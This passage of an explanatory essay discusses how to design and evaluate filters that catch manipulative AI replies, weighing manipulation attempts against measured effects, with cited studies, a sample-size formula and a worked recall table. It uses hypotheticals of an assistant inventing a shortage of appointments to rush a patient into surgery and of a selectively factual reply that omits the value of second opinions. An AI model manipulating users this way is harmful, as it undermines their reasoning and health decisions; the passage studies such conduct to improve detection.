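These studies mostly concern political opinions, so they don't show that emotional wording is weak everywhere. In the farewell experiments, emotional pressure did keep people chatting. It may work better for getting someone to do something small right away than for changing a considered view, though no study has compared the two with the same readers.

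If information is what persuades people, most of the filters in earlier sections check for the wrong thing. A reply to the patient considering a second opinion might read: "Your surgeon's complication rate is below the national average. The next free date after this one is in March. Nine in ten patients are walking within two days." All three statements could be true. The reply contains no guilt, urgency or praise, but it omits that second opinions sometimes lead to a different treatment. A word list would have nothing to match, and a filter that flagged dense factual writing would also flag encyclopedia articles. An LLM judge could check the facts and look for omissions, but it would need medical knowledge, and somebody would have to decide which omissions matter.

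### The case for targeting the attempt

A developer might reply that a filter needn't predict effects, because manipulation can be wrong even when it fails. If an assistant invents a shortage of appointments to rush the patient into surgery, it has treated her badly even if she phones the hospital and finds out that the shortage isn't real.

Akbulut and colleagues separate process harm from outcome harm. In their view, manipulation always causes process harm because it tries to get around a person's ability to reason. It causes outcome harm only if it succeeds and the result is bad for that person. El-Sayed, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, write that existing efforts to reduce harm have prioritized outcomes. The DeepMind team took its eight cues from that paper.

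An attempt to persuade is also easier for a filter to detect than its effect, because the filter runs before the user reads the reply. It can only predict the effect, which varies between readers. In the DeepMind experiments, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States showed a significant difference in how often people changed their views or acted. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the AI Security Institute's work, the speaker explains that automated checks can find persuasive arguments in a model's replies, but that the effect of those arguments depends on the reader and what they already think. The institute's team therefore relies on randomised trials to measure influence.

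A filter based only on effects would also block good advice. In the Sabour experiments, the neutral adviser got 31.7% of participants to switch to the best purchase. A filter for belief change would flag those conversations, along with any reply that persuaded someone with a head injury to go to hospital. To avoid this, the filter would have to determine whether the new belief or choice was worse for the user, which is often harder than classifying the wording.

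Targeting attempts at manipulation also has problems, because labellers often disagree about what counts as manipulation and any list of cues will match some justified warnings. The selective reply about surgery might not match any such list, though it could do more harm than a clumsy guilt trip.

A filter that checks single replies is usually better aimed at attempts to manipulate than at successful manipulation, because blocking a deceptive or exploitative reply is justified whether or not it would have worked. Evidence about what changes people's minds can still help a developer decide which kinds of attempt to look for. The results so far suggest looking for selective or false information as well as appeals to guilt and fear.

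### What recall means for each target

If a filter is meant to catch attempts to persuade, developers can measure its recall as in the earlier cases, by having people or models label each reply. Every reply can be labeled, though others may dispute the labels.

If the target is the effect, no individual reply can have a reliable label. A user whose rating rises by ten points might have changed her mind anyway, and nobody can observe what she would have believed without the reply. Researchers can only compare the average shift in randomly assigned groups. The number of people they need in each group for a reasonable chance (about 80%) of detecting a difference is roughly:

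people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

PUPPET's standard deviation is 22 points, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 310 people per group, and a 1-point difference about 7,700. Testing thousands of replies individually would be impractical, so researchers have to test kinds of reply instead.

Once they know the average effect of each kind, they can calculate the share of the total harmful shift that comes from flagged replies:

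effect caught = total shift from flagged replies ÷ total shift from all harmful replies

In an invented example, 100 replies use guilt or fear and shift their readers toward a harmful choice by an average of 1 point. Another 50 use selective facts and shift their readers by an average of 6 points. A filter flags 90 of the first group and 5 of the second.

| What the developer measures | Calculation | Result |
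|---|---|---|
| Recall, if only guilt and fear count as attempts | 90 ÷ 100 | 90% |
| Recall, if selective facts count too | 95 ÷ 150 | 63% |
| Share of the harmful shift caught | (90 × 1 + 5 × 6) ÷ (100 × 1 + 50 × 6) | 30% |

Every row describes the same filter. The first figure measures how well it finds familiar tactics, and a developer who reported only that figure would leave out that 70% of the harmful shift came from replies the filter let through.

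The last figure depends on effects measured in experiments, which may not carry over to ordinary use. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasion found in studies hasn't appeared in the real world. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that the researchers who ran the institute's large political experiments also recognise that people outside a study may rarely spend long on arguments full of information. If ordinary users skimmed the selective facts, and the average shift fell from 6 points to 1, the same filter would catch 63% of the harmful shift instead of 30%.
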